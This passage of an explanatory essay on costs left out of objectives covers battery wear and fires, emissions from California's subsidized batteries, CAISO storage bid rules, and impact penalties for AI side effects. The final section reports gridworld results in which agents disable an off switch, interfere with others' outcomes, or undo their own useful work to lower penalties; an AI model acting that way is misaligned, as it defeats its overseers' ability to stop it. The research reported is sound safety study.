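| Comparing studies | About six months, two groups | Omissions in either study | Omissions common to both |
| Accident investigations | Several years, 55 fires | Rare and severe failures | Slow losses |

Comparing the two vehicle-to-grid studies was quick and cheap because both groups had already done the expensive testing. Field records cost little to collect once a battery has sensors, but they arrive late. By the time researchers had eight years of data on the first German home batteries, manufacturers had moved on to newer products. The fires were the most expensive source of information, and much of the cost fell on companies that had to shut down batteries that had not burned.

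More laboratory testing would probably not have prevented the fires, because the defects were too rare. Suppose one cell in 100,000 has a dangerous defect. A test campaign with 700 cells would have a 0.7% chance of including one. A 1.5 MWh battery built from cells like Mat4Bat's would contain about 25,000 cells and have a 22% chance. Five hundred such batteries would contain about 125 defective cells. Inspecting every cell at the factory might find them, but laboratory studies of how typical cells age would not.

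A few dozen cells observed for a year are enough to measure slow losses, because every cell ages at rest. Some of these losses appear only when a test combines the controller with the battery, as the year-long experiment did.

### Which costs theory predicted

Chemists understood calendar aging well before most dispatch models included it. Reniers and colleagues cite a first-principles model of capacity loss from 2004, but in 2017 they found that economic studies of grid storage still almost exclusively used the simplest battery models. The delay was in adding existing knowledge about this cost to the objective.

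The Warwick study also began partly with theory. Uddin and colleagues had noticed in the Hawaii group's work that the worst schedule, relative to the energy exchanged, was one where the car rested at work and sold nothing at home. They reasoned that a controller could do better by changing the car's charge level during those rests, and their simulation supported this.

Theory was less helpful about bursts of power, which the Stanford researchers expected to do harm until the test showed otherwise. An engineer who added a penalty for acceleration without testing it would have made the objective less accurate while thinking it was more complete.

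Engineers could have partly predicted the danger of leaving batteries fully charged, because they already knew that full cells age faster. But the South Korean government set its charge limits only after at least 28 fires, although the first investigation had 23 of them to study. The second investigation team made progress by examining how operators had run the batteries as well as how they had built the sites.

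All these costs eventually showed up in the battery as lost capacity, higher resistance or fire. But a battery's effect on power plant emissions cannot be detected by examining the battery, so evaluators in California had to find it by comparing when batteries charged and discharged with the fuels power plants were burning at those times.

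## Costs that fall on others: emissions from subsidized batteries in California

A battery owner who ignores degradation eventually loses revenue, but loses nothing if the battery causes power plants to burn more gas. California subsidized batteries on the condition that they reduce greenhouse gas emissions, but for several years those batteries increased them.

### A climate law and an efficiency standard

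California set up the Self-Generation Incentive Program in 2001 to ease peak demand on the grid. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) oversees the program, which helps homes and businesses pay for their own generators and, since 2009, for batteries. A 2009 law shifted the program's purpose toward cutting emissions. The state may fund only technologies that the commission determines will reduce emissions, according to the CPUC's *Self-Generation Incentive Program Greenhouse Gas Staff Proposal* (2018).

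In 2012 the commission turned this condition into an efficiency standard for batteries. By 2016 the standard required a battery to return at least 66.5% of the energy it took in, averaged over ten years.

Efficiency is only part of what determines a battery's emissions. Let $m_c$ be the emissions per kWh from the power plants that produce more while the battery charges, and $m_d$ the emissions per kWh from the plants that produce less while it discharges. With round-trip efficiency $\eta$, the battery takes in $1/\eta$ kWh for every kWh it returns, so it reduces emissions only if

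$$m_c < \eta\, m_d.$$

A battery with an efficiency of 66.5% can avoid raising emissions only if the grid is at least a third cleaner when it charges than when it discharges. The commission regulated efficiency but left the timing of charging and discharging to customers' electricity tariffs. Its staff later described this as an implicit assumption that retail prices would lead batteries to charge when the grid was clean and discharge when it was dirty.

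### Shaving a peak and recharging at once

Many businesses pay a demand charge, a monthly fee based on the highest power they draw. The fee often depends on the customer's own peak, even if that peak comes when the grid has power to spare. A battery can lower the fee by supplying part of the building's power during the peak.

Suppose a hotel pays $20 per kilowatt of monthly peak demand, and its demand jumps for an hour on 20 evenings a month. Its battery supplies 100 kWh during that hour, which lowers the peak by 100 kilowatts and saves $2,000 a month. At 74% efficiency, the battery needs 135 kWh to recharge. A gas plant that emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh meets any change in demand in the evening. The table shows how one day's emissions depend on when the battery recharges.

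| Time of recharging | Emissions per kWh | Added by charging | Avoided by discharging | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the peak | 0.40 kg | 54 kg | 40 kg | +14 kg |
| Overnight | 0.35 kg | 47 kg | 40 kg | +7 kg |
| Midday, with surplus solar | 0 kg | 0 kg | 40 kg | −40 kg |

In the first case, a more efficient battery would add less to emissions, but even one with no losses would leave them unchanged, because it would move demand from one gas-powered hour to another. An efficiency standard therefore cannot make that schedule reduce emissions.

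The hotel has good reason to recharge at once. If demand jumped again that evening while the battery was empty, the hotel could lose the whole month's saving. The lost energy costs much less, about $105 a month if electricity is 15 cents per kWh.

According to CALSSA's *SGIP Greenhouse Gas Rules* (2019), a factsheet from a California solar and storage trade group, commercial batteries raised emissions mainly because they discharged to cut a customer's peak and recharged immediately afterward. This increased the customer's energy use without moving any demand to cleaner hours.

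The carbon price would have to reach roughly $6,700 a tonne before the hotel switched the battery off, because the battery saves about $1,895 a month after energy losses and adds about 281 kg of emissions. A much lower price could persuade the hotel to wait until midday to recharge, since waiting would reduce its savings only slightly if second peaks are rare.

### How evaluators measured the emissions

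An evaluator can't observe which power plant responds to a particular battery. The program's evaluators infer it from the wholesale electricity price, by asking how efficient a gas plant would have to be to break even at that price. If $p$ is the price, $v$ the plant's other running costs per MWh, $g$ the price of gas per unit of heat, $k$ the carbon dioxide released per unit of heat and $a$ the price of carbon, the plant's emissions per MWh are

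$$m = k\,\frac{p - v}{g + a k}.$$

For example, suppose electricity sells for $40 per MWh, gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (Btu), carbon costs $15 a tonne and other running costs are $3 per MWh. Gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so a gas plant that just breaks even at that price emits about 409 kg per MWh, or 0.41 kg per kWh. When solar farms are producing more than the grid can use, the emissions rate is zero, because extra demand uses power that would otherwise be wasted.

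A battery's effect on emissions over a year is then

$$\sum_t m_t\,(c_t - d_t)\,\Delta t,$$

where $c_t$ and $d_t$ are its charging and discharging power, as in the dispatch problem. This has the same form as revenue, with emissions in place of prices. Subtracting it from revenue at a price $w$ per kilogram gives

$$\sum_t (p_t + w\,m_t)(d_t - c_t)\,\Delta t,$$

which is the original objective with a higher electricity price in dirtier hours. Emissions are therefore much easier to add to the objective than wear, which depends on the battery's history. The difficulty lies in measuring $m_t$ and in giving the owner a reason to include it.

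Itron's *2016 SGIP Advanced Energy Storage Impact Evaluation* (2017) covered 716 battery projects. The consultants analyzed metered data from 259 nonresidential projects. They could not assess residential projects in detail because the data were poor, but home batteries made up only 4% of the program's battery capacity.

The batteries reduced load during the grid's peak hours and lowered customers' own peaks, and probably their bills, but the program was missing its goal of reducing emissions. Itron's evaluators mainly blamed tariffs that did not match the hours when emissions were highest.

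The larger projects, which received part of their subsidy for performance, averaged 74% efficiency. The smaller ones averaged 44%, largely because cooling and electronics kept drawing power while the batteries sat idle. Without that idle consumption, many of the least efficient batteries would have reached 60% to 80%. CPUC staff report that the evaluations for both 2016 and 2017 found average increases in emissions regardless of efficiency, so low efficiency doesn't fully explain the problem.

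Of the 222 projects whose tariffs Itron knew, only nine had no demand charge. Those nine responded closely to energy prices. In summer, they discharged most from around noon to late afternoon, when their tariff was highest. But a tariff with a midday peak encouraged batteries to discharge while solar power was plentiful. In 2017 the commission moved the peak period for San Diego's utility to between 4 and 9 p.m., and the state's two other large electric utilities had similar changes pending.

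### The 2019 rules

In 2018 a working group of battery companies, program administrators, consumer advocates and commission staff looked for rules that would reduce emissions. It ran more than 5,000 simulations, using five companies' own models and one public model. Many scenarios reduced both bills and emissions. But the staff could not say how much of their savings customers would give up to reduce emissions, because the simulations compared bill savings with zero instead of with what a battery could save if it ignored emissions.

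The staff then proposed a public emissions signal, a data feed showing the grid's current emissions rate every five minutes, with forecasts for the next 72 hours and beyond. Battery software could use the signal to account for emissions, but the signal alone would not penalize or limit them, so the proposal also gave owners several reasons to act on it.

| Proposed rule | Who it covers | How it works |
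|---|---|---|
| Lower payments for poor emissions results | New commercial batteries | Penalty |
| At least 130 cycles a year | New commercial batteries | Constraint |
| At least 75% of charging from on-site solar | New home batteries | Constraint |
| At least 85% efficiency over a single cycle | New home batteries | Constraint |
| A tariff whose peak starts at 4 p.m. or later | New home batteries | Constraint on the owner that changes the battery's prices |
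| Lower total emissions each year, or a ban on new applications | Developers with ten or more new home batteries | Constraint on the fleet, enforced by suspension |

For commercial batteries, the program would pay 40% of the subsidy at the start and the rest over five years. A battery that cut emissions by more than 25 kg per kWh of capacity would receive its full payment for the year. A smaller cut would cost it 25% of that payment, an increase of up to 25 kg would cost 50%, and a larger increase would cost all of it. (Elsewhere, the same proposal sets the threshold for full payment at 10 kg.)

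If the subsidy were $300 per kWh of capacity, the yearly payment would be $36. Commercial batteries saved their owners about $31 to $34 per kWh on bills in 2024, so the largest penalty would be similar to a year's savings. That is enough to affect dispatch, but the penalty rises in steps, which weakens the incentive. An owner would lose $18 whether the battery raised emissions by 1 kg or 24 kg, and so would gain nothing by reducing the increase within that range. The penalty would also end with the payments after five years, when the staff planned to rely on fleet rules instead.

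The fleet rules would apply to a fleet's total emissions, so a developer could offset an increase from one battery with a reduction from another. They would also make the company that usually supplies the software responsible for compliance, rather than each homeowner.

The CPUC set the final rules in its *Decision Approving Greenhouse Gas Emission Reduction Requirements* (2019). The decision set its own enforcement standards, so the percentages above reflect the staff's design, not the final terms. It required administrators to provide the emissions signal and evaluators to report on developers' fleets, according to the *2024 SGIP Impact Evaluation* (2026) by Verdant Associates, the consulting firm that now evaluates the program. The decision also set different requirements for "new" projects, whose owners completed their applications on or after April 1, 2020, and for older "legacy" projects.

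### How much of the improvement the rules explain

Emissions did fall. The table gives the yearly change in emissions per kWh of battery capacity, with negative numbers for reductions.

| Year | Homes | Businesses and other sites | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −3.6 kg | +16 kg | Increase |
| 2019 | −8.1 kg | +3.9 kg | Increase of 559 tonnes |
| 2020 | −10.7 kg | | −2.3 kg |
| 2022 | −16 kg | | −9.8 kg |
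| 2024 | −18.8 kg | −9.6 kg | −14.0 kg |

The first two rows are from Verdant Associates' *2019 SGIP Energy Storage Impact Evaluation* (2021). Utility Dive reports the figures for 2020 and 2022 from a talk by one of the firm's consultants. The figures are not entirely consistent, since the latest evaluation gives a 2019 reduction of only 4 kg for homes. But the direction is clear, and by 2024 the program's batteries were cutting emissions by 28,433 tonnes a year. That estimate comes from metered data on 2,006 home batteries and 1,318 at other sites, out of nearly 52,000.

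Much of the improvement came before the new rules took effect in 2020. The emissions increase from nonresidential batteries fell by three-quarters between 2018 and 2019. Battery companies may have started adjusting their software early, since several had helped the working group and knew what to expect. But other changes were also reducing emissions.

Solar power was probably the most important factor. To claim a federal tax credit for solar and storage, homes had to charge their batteries only from their own panels, and businesses had to do so at least 75% of the time. In 2019, Verdant Associates found that home batteries paired with solar got 99.8% of their charge from it. The tax credit's rules moved charging into the cleanest part of the day, though they did not refer to emissions. By the end of 2024, about 97% of the program's home batteries were paired with solar panels.

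Tariffs had changed too, with peak prices now running from 4 to 9 p.m., when emissions are usually high. Newer commercial batteries were also more efficient. Those first paid in 2020 or later averaged 86% efficiency in 2024, compared with 71% to 73% for those first paid in 2018 or earlier.

New home batteries did not reduce emissions much more than legacy ones in 2024, which suggests that the rules for new projects were not the main cause. Average reductions ranged only from 18 to 22 kg per kWh across all payment years, and both groups were large, with about 15,000 legacy batteries and 34,000 new ones. This comparison can't rule out an effect, because the emissions of legacy fleets were also tracked under the decision, and a developer may run the same software on old and new batteries. A better test would compare subsidized batteries with unsubsidized ones on the same tariffs, but the evaluations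 compare each battery only with having no battery.

Some home batteries still raise emissions when their owners can save more that way. About 6% of home batteries paired with solar charged overnight in 2024, twice the share of the year before. Verdant Associates suggest that their owners were using cheap overnight tariffs for electric cars. Congress had by then removed the solar charging requirement from the tax credit, which may have made it easier to switch to overnight charging. The batteries that charged overnight saved $33 per kWh of capacity on bills, compared with $21 for batteries that charged from solar and discharged only at peak prices. But they raised emissions by 5 kg per kWh, while solar-charged batteries as a whole cut them by 22 kg. On these figures, a carbon charge would have to exceed roughly $440 a tonne to cancel the $12 advantage.

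Verdant Associates also simulated how the batteries would have performed in 2024 with perfect knowledge of the year's demand and solar output. Home batteries run to minimize emissions cut them by 92 kg per kWh, about three times their actual reduction. Batteries run to minimize bills cut emissions by only 31 to 35 kg per kWh across homes and businesses. Minimizing bills therefore now reduces emissions, unlike with the commercial batteries of 2016, but by much less than is possible.

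Part of the gap would cost owners almost nothing to close. Most home batteries run for two or three hours at full power, so one that starts discharging at 4 p.m. can be empty before 7, when emissions often peak. Waiting until 7 or 8 would save its owner virtually the same amount. Software that considers only the bill could choose either time, but even a very small penalty on emissions would make it choose the later one. Closing the rest of the gap would cost owners more. In the simulations, home batteries that minimized emissions saved their owners less money than the real ones did.

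### Costs that a longer plan can't reveal

Planning further ahead can reveal the cost of battery wear, but not the harm from the hotel's emissions. Over ten years, the hotel's battery would add nearly 34 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and none of that would appear in its revenue or costs, however accurate the forecast. Like the vase that the box-moving robot breaks, the emissions are left out of the objective.

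Measuring a battery's emissions takes wholesale electricity prices, gas prices and an assumption about which power plant would respond, so inspecting the battery wouldn't reveal them. The estimate has to be updated as the grid changes. WattTime, the nonprofit that produces the emissions signal, released a new version in 2022 after the commission revised its assumptions.

Owners also had little reason to check for higher emissions, since their bills were probably falling. The increase was discovered because the commission required yearly evaluations that included net emissions. Even so, the first evaluation came five years after the efficiency standard, and nearly three more years passed before the new rules covered any applications.

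After the cost is measured, someone still has to make the operator bear it. Gas plants in California pay for their carbon emissions, so wholesale electricity prices already include part of the cost. But the program's customers paid retail tariffs, and a fixed tariff may not reflect how emissions vary from hour to hour. The commission could use tariffs, payments or limits on charging to give owners a reason to reduce emissions, but each would work only while it remained in force.

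Reducing emissions further would also increase battery wear, which the owner pays for. In Verdant Associates' simulations, optimized home batteries discharged up to 27% of their capacity in an average peak hour, while actual home batteries discharged no more than 7%. An owner who accounts for the cost of wear but not emissions will therefore skip some cycles that would have reduced emissions. Under the 2016 tariffs, when a typical cycle raised emissions, accounting for wear would have limited the increase.

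## Who decides the cost: storage bids in the California market

Battery owners have a financial reason to track wear but not emissions, and in California's wholesale market they mostly control dispatch through bids. An owner bids the lowest price at which the battery will discharge and the highest price it will pay to charge, and CAISO's software decides when the battery runs. A wide gap between the two bids prevents cycles that earn too little. But CAISO can't observe what a cycle costs the owner, and an owner with little competition can earn more by exaggerating that cost.

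### When CAISO lowers a bid

Power lines limit how much electricity an area can import. Suppose a town needs 350 MW, its lines can bring in 300 MW, and one company owns all the batteries in town. CAISO has to buy the last 50 MW from that company at almost any price it bids, so the company has what economists call local market power.

CAISO's *Storage Design and Modeling* (2026) explains how the market limits storage bids. For each battery, CAISO calculates a default energy bid, an estimate of what it costs the owner to supply a megawatt-hour. When conditions would let an owner use local market power, CAISO caps the bid at the higher of this estimate and the competitive price at that location.

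If the default bid is too high, the owner can still charge too much for the battery's energy. If it is too low, CAISO may discharge the battery too early, because the real-time market plans only a short time ahead. The bid therefore has to reflect what the energy could earn later.

### The current formula

For discharging, the default energy bid is

$$1.1 \times \max\left(\frac{p_c}{\eta} + v,\; p_N\right),$$

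where $p_c$ is the average price of the energy needed to charge the battery, $\eta$ is its round-trip efficiency and $v$ is its variable operating cost per MWh. For a battery that can run for $N$ hours, $p_N$ is the $N$th-highest hourly price of the day. (If $p_c$ is negative, CAISO counts it as zero.) The real-time version takes both prices from the day-ahead market.

The price $p_N$ stands for the revenue the owner gives up by selling early. Suppose a four-hour battery is full by mid-afternoon, and the day's four highest prices will be $70, $90, $80 and $60, from 5 to 9 p.m. If the battery sells an hour's worth of energy at 3 p.m., it will have to skip one of those four hours, and the owner would choose the $60 one. Selling at 3 p.m. therefore makes sense only if the price then is above $60.

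If a battery charges at $17 per MWh and is 85% efficient, the energy costs $20 per MWh sold. With no operating cost, the default bid is based on the larger of $20 and $60, and comes to $66. An operating cost of $30 raises the first figure to $50, which is still below $60, so the default bid stays at $66. The operating cost has no effect until it passes $40. In CAISO's worked example, a battery with an operating cost of $10 has the same default bid as one with no operating cost, and that cost would have to exceed roughly $33 to change the bid.

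A battery owner who will sell stored energy today anyway can choose between 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. by comparing only the prices, because selling causes about the same wear at either time. Wear matters when the owner is deciding whether to run a cycle at all.

The omission does more harm on the charging side. The default charging bid uses the same formula without $v$, so in this example it is also $66. An owner expecting very high evening prices might offer to charge at up to $80 and discharge at $100 or more. After CAISO lowers both bids to $66, the software can schedule both charging and discharging at that price. The owner would then spend $77.65 on charging energy for each MWh sold, losing $11.65 before counting wear.

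### What owners report as operating costs

Degradation enters the default bid through the operating cost $v$, a fixed price per MWh meant to cover cycling and the replacement of lost capacity with new cells. CAISO sets $v$ to zero unless the owner negotiates a value.

CAISO's *2026 Variable Operations and Maintenance Cost Review* (2026) summarizes the 61 negotiated values by the type of document that supports them.

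| Supporting document | Batteries | Average per MWh | Median per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term service agreement | 39 | $17.87 | $14.74 |
| Power purchase agreement | 6 | $28.23 | $31.20 |
| Projected costs | 16 | $34.48 | $30.82 |

CAISO trusts the service agreements most because they come from manufacturers and describe the work they cover. The other documents don't show which costs the owner has included, and the values based on them are much higher. The difference could mean that owners are exaggerating, or that batteries without a service agreement cost more to maintain. The whole group may also be unrepresentative, since owners with low costs had little reason to negotiate.

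In August 2026 CAISO proposed replacing the default of zero with $14.74, the median from the service agreements. Owners could still negotiate a different value. CAISO planned to seek approval on October 26, and in early November its project page, *2026 Variable operations and maintenance cost review* (2026), still listed that date without an outcome. The new default would show wear in CAISO's records, but it wouldn't change the $66 bid in the example, because $20 plus $14.74 is well below $60.

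### The July 2026 proposal

In July CAISO proposed a new formula for the default bid itself. Its main complaints about the current one are that day-ahead prices can be out of date by the time the battery runs, and that a single value for the whole day ignores how the value of stored energy changes. The proposed real-time bid for discharging is

$$k \times \max\left(1.1\,v,\; 1.4\,p_N,\; 1.1\,g\right).$$

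The time-of-day factor $k$ is 1.4 before the hour that sets $p_N$, and 1 from that hour on. The gas floor $g$ is the fuel cost of a gas plant that burns 11.068 million Btu per MWh. CAISO would also scale $p_N$ up when recent real-time prices had been higher than day-ahead prices, but would never scale it down. The formula leaves out the cost of charging because the owner has already paid it by the time the battery can discharge. The day-ahead bid would use the same formula without $k$.

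An earlier draft from May had a time-of-day factor between 0.6 and 1.4 and did not separately multiply $p_N$ by 1.4 in real time. Several battery companies and utilities objected to any factor below 1, and CAISO removed those values. The table shows each version applied to the example, assuming no scaling and cheap gas.

| Version | Highest default bid | Lowest default bid |
|---|---|---|
| Current formula | $66 | $66 |
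| May draft | $84 | $36 |
| July proposal | $117.60 | $84 |

The lowest bid in the July proposal equals the highest in the May draft. The gas floor would apply only if gas cost more than about $6.90 per million Btu.

Operating cost would matter even less to the discharging bid, because it would have to exceed about $76 to have any effect. But the default charging bid would always be lower than the discharging bid by $v$, the registered cost of wear. This difference includes nothing for energy losses.

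### The owners' case

Owners mainly fear that CAISO will sell their energy too soon. In CAISO's *Comments on Straw Proposal for Uplift, Default Energy Outage Management* (2026), the California Energy Storage Alliance, a trade group, argues that the higher factor before the peak makes this less likely. An early sale also hurts the grid, since the battery may have nothing left when demand is highest. Because CAISO can lower bids, a default bid that is too low can force an honest owner to sell at a loss. One that is too high has no effect on that owner, whose own bid is already below it.

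The 1.4 multiplier comes from the default bid for hydroelectric plants, which also have a limited amount of energy to sell. CAISO chose it so that a plant would run no more than four hours a day on 95% to 99% of days. The alliance considers that limit a good match for a four-hour battery. CAISO also says that if batteries had lower default bids than hydro plants, the market might use the batteries first whenever it lowered both kinds of bids. Vistra, a power company, defends the gas floor as the cost of replacing the stored energy.

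Owners also object that nobody knows the evening's prices in advance. Suppose that at 8 p.m. there is one chance in ten that a plant failure will push a later price to $500, and that the price will otherwise be $45. One hour of stored energy is then worth about $90 per MWh on average, more than the July proposal's $84. A formula based on one forecast price omits the value of being ready for such an event.

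In comments that CAISO collected, AES, another power company, points out a feedback problem. The scaling step compares recent prices at the battery's own location, but CAISO may have held those prices down by lowering the battery's bids. Those reductions could then make the next default bid too low.

### The monitor's objection

CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, which watches for the abuse of market power, objected in August. In *Comments on Storage Design and Modeling* (2026), the monitor argued that the proposal would significantly overstate batteries' costs "in nearly all instances". The two multipliers together make the default bid 1.96 times $p_N$ before the peak, and $p_N$ is already an estimate of the day's highest opportunity cost. The monitor's analysis had found that raising the time-of-day factor above about 1.3 or 1.4 brings little further benefit.

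The monitor is most concerned about the peak, when local market power is most likely to be a problem. In the example, the battery has four hours of energy at 5 p.m. and four expensive hours ahead. If it skips one of them, it can sell that energy only after 9 p.m., say for $45, so the cost of selling has fallen from $60 to $45. But the fourth-highest price comes at 8 p.m., so the proposal would keep the default bid at $117.60 until then, more than two and a half times the cost.

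The monitor checked prices for all of CAISO's batteries in 2024 and 2025 and found that the fourth-highest price fell most often between 9 and 10 p.m., in about 18% of cases. On many other days it fell in the morning, so the factor would drop to 1 before the afternoon, when owners most need protection from an early sale. The monitor suggests lowering the factor at the first of the four most expensive hours, but no earlier than 5 p.m. It also suggests letting the factor fall below 1 during the peak and removing the 1.4 multiplier on $p_N$, or at most keeping the current 1.1.

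The Public Advocates Office, which represents utility customers, questions the hydro study behind that multiplier. The study used prices from October 2017 to September 2018 at four trading hubs and assumed plants could store water for up to three months. It measured how many hours a plant ran, but not whether those were the right hours. The office says a default bid that is too high could lead CAISO to run gas plants at the peak while batteries sit unused, or let a battery set an inflated price for everyone.

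The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring also rejects the gas floor. Gas prices affect a battery only through electricity prices, which the formula already includes. The monitor argues that if accurate estimates put batteries ahead of hydro plants, the market should run them in that order.

The monitor and the owners both support the upward scaling and a higher factor before the peak. In the monitor's simulations for August 2025, default bids that varied over the day raised batteries' net revenue. The owners' strongest argument, that an early sale leaves the battery empty, supports a high bid in the afternoon but not at 7 p.m. The possibility of a price spike could justify some margin during the peak, but nobody has shown that 40% is the right amount. CAISO planned a draft final proposal by the end of 2026, so the numbers may still change.

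### Omission and exaggeration

When the party that knows a cost gains by misreporting it, an operator that relies on its reports risks exaggeration, but ignoring them risks leaving the cost out. A default wear cost of zero protected against exaggeration, but it was wrong for almost any real battery. The negotiated values are probably closer to the truth, though the least documented ones are also the highest.

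The formula determines how much an owner can gain by exaggerating the cost. Under the current formula, an owner in the example who reports $30 instead of $10 gains nothing, because both figures give a default bid of $66. Under the July proposal, reporting $30 would still not raise the discharging bid, and it would lower the charging bid by $20, which could leave the battery with less energy than the owner wanted. CAISO also considered a simpler alternative that uses one regional price for the whole day and adds $v$ at the end, so each dollar of exaggeration would raise the discharging bid by a dollar.

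Other market rules create similar incentives. CAISO pays extra to batteries whose market revenue doesn't cover the costs in their bids, so a higher bid can mean a larger payment. Federal regulators have approved changes to these payments meant to limit gaming, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves CAISO Energy Storage Bid Cost Recovery Changes* (2025). The monitor still thinks the rules give owners poor incentives, because they shield a battery from real-time prices when it has too little charge to deliver what it sold the day before.

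CAISO is also discussing a more fundamental change that would give reported wear much more influence. Instead of bidding for every hour, an owner would submit one bid for ending the period with more or less stored energy. The market software would plan the cycles, using the registered operating cost as the minimum gap between buying and selling prices. This would spare owners some forecasting. But in comments to CAISO, NextEra Energy and the trade group ACP-California worry that owners would lose control over how often their batteries cycle. Today owners can limit cycling by bidding a wide gap between charging and discharging prices.

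Suppose wear costs $30 per MWh but the owner has accepted the $14.74 default. The software would run a cycle that earns $20 after charging costs, and the owner would lose $10. If the owner registered $50 instead, the software would skip a cycle that would earn $40, which might suit an owner who profits from a local shortage.

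## Penalizing side effects that nobody has listed

CAISO and battery owners disagree about what a cycle costs, but both know that a battery's bid should include wear. The designer of an AI system may not know which side effects to penalize, because nobody can list everything in a room that the box-moving robot described by Amodei and colleagues might damage. An impact measure is a general penalty on an agent's effect on its environment, meant to cover side effects that nobody listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding every omitted attribute fixed has the same aim, but an impact measure also has to define what counts as a change.

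### What to compare the world with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide an impact penalty into two choices: a baseline state to compare the world with, and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation measure and $\beta$ is the penalty weight.

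They chose a penalty over a constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes. A rule that forbade making the starting state unreachable would stop a robot from breaking eggs for an omelette, however much its owner wanted one. If the penalty is weighted suitably, the robot will still break the eggs to earn the reward for the omelette, but it will walk around a vase rather than break it to save a few seconds.

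The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works when only the agent changes the environment, but otherwise it also penalizes the agent for changes that other people make. The agent can then have a reason to prevent those changes, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In one of their examples, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent crossing the restaurant can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

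The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to touch it. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own useful work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. After collecting the reward, the agent can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

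Their preferred baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing during the latest step only. It adapts an idea from Turner and colleagues. The penalty for each change applies once, when the agent makes it, so undoing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty.

This version needs a correction for delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the end of that step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. To detect the harm, the method simulates and compares two futures in which the agent stays idle, one starting after the action and the other after a step of doing nothing.

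### How to measure the change

Krakovna and colleagues build their measures on reachability, or how easily an agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big].$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma_r$ equals 1, $R$ is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching $y$.

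Unreachability, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Any irreversible change raises it to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability instead looks at every state $y$ in the set of possible states $\mathcal{S}$ and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y),\, 0\big).$$

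This measure increases with the amount of damage, but each additional broken vase adds less to it. Suppose a room holds 100 vases and the agent could break any of them. Without discounting, breaking one vase makes half of the room's states unreachable, those in which that vase is whole. A second broken vase removes another quarter of the states and a third removes another eighth, so the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That could correct the imbalance, but people would again have to do some of the work of specifying what matters.

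Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation replaces states with a set of $n$ other reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the agent's task:

$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|A_j(s_t) - A_j(s'_t)\big|,$$

where $A_j(s)$ is the most reward of type $j$ the agent could still collect from state $s$. If the set contained one reward for each intact vase, each broken vase would add equally to the penalty, but a designer who chose that set would already be thinking about vases. The absolute value means that the agent also pays for becoming more capable. Relative reachability counts only losses, although researchers can use either rule with either measure.

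Some of the same researchers later proposed a penalty based on future tasks. Let $p_i$ be the probability that someone will give the agent task $i$ next, and $V_i(s)$ how well it could do that task from state $s$. In the notation above, the penalty is roughly

$$\sum_i p_i \max\big(V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t),\, 0\big).$$

A robot that breaks a vase can no longer carry it to the table tomorrow, so it receives a penalty that increases with the likelihood of that request. Comparing with a baseline is still necessary, because otherwise the robot would have an incentive to save the sushi in case someone asked for it later.

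### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. They trained a simple reinforcement learning agent for 10,000 episodes and repeated each test 20 times. The table shows how agents behaved under discounted relative reachability that counted only losses.

| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
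| Sushi on a belt | Takes the sushi | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi |
| Vase on a belt | Saves the vase | Saves it, then puts it back | Saves the vase |
| Box in the way | Pushes it safely | Pushes it safely | Pushes it safely |
| Off switch | Leaves it working | Disables it | Not tested |

Relative reachability and attainable utility both passed the first three tests when used with the stepwise baseline. But an agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, so those two tests mainly show whether a penalty creates a new problem.

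In the box test, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer path pushes it aside. The agent without a penalty took the short path and scored 0. The agent with the unreachability penalty also scored 0 with every baseline, because it can't fully restore the starting position after either push. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led the agent to take the longer path, because a box in a corner closes off more states than one pushed aside.

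In the off-switch test, the switch can end the episode before the agent reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those also penalized for gains left it alone. This is likely because an agent that can't be switched off can reach more states than one that has been, and a measure of losses alone doesn't include that gain. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can hinder an agent from making changes people want.

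The researchers chose the penalty weight separately for each penalty and each room. They tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance function that counted side effects and was hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a function for a real task could put it straight into the objective. The agent also had a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if it did nothing.

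Neither condition is easy to meet outside a gridworld. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that computing reachability between all pairs of states is impractical in more complex environments, and suggest using a sample of representative states. They also describe a problem with the stepwise baseline. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so an agent driving the car would not be penalized for spilling the coffee. Following the road would be a better baseline than doing nothing, but it applies only to driving.

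### Treating the objective as evidence

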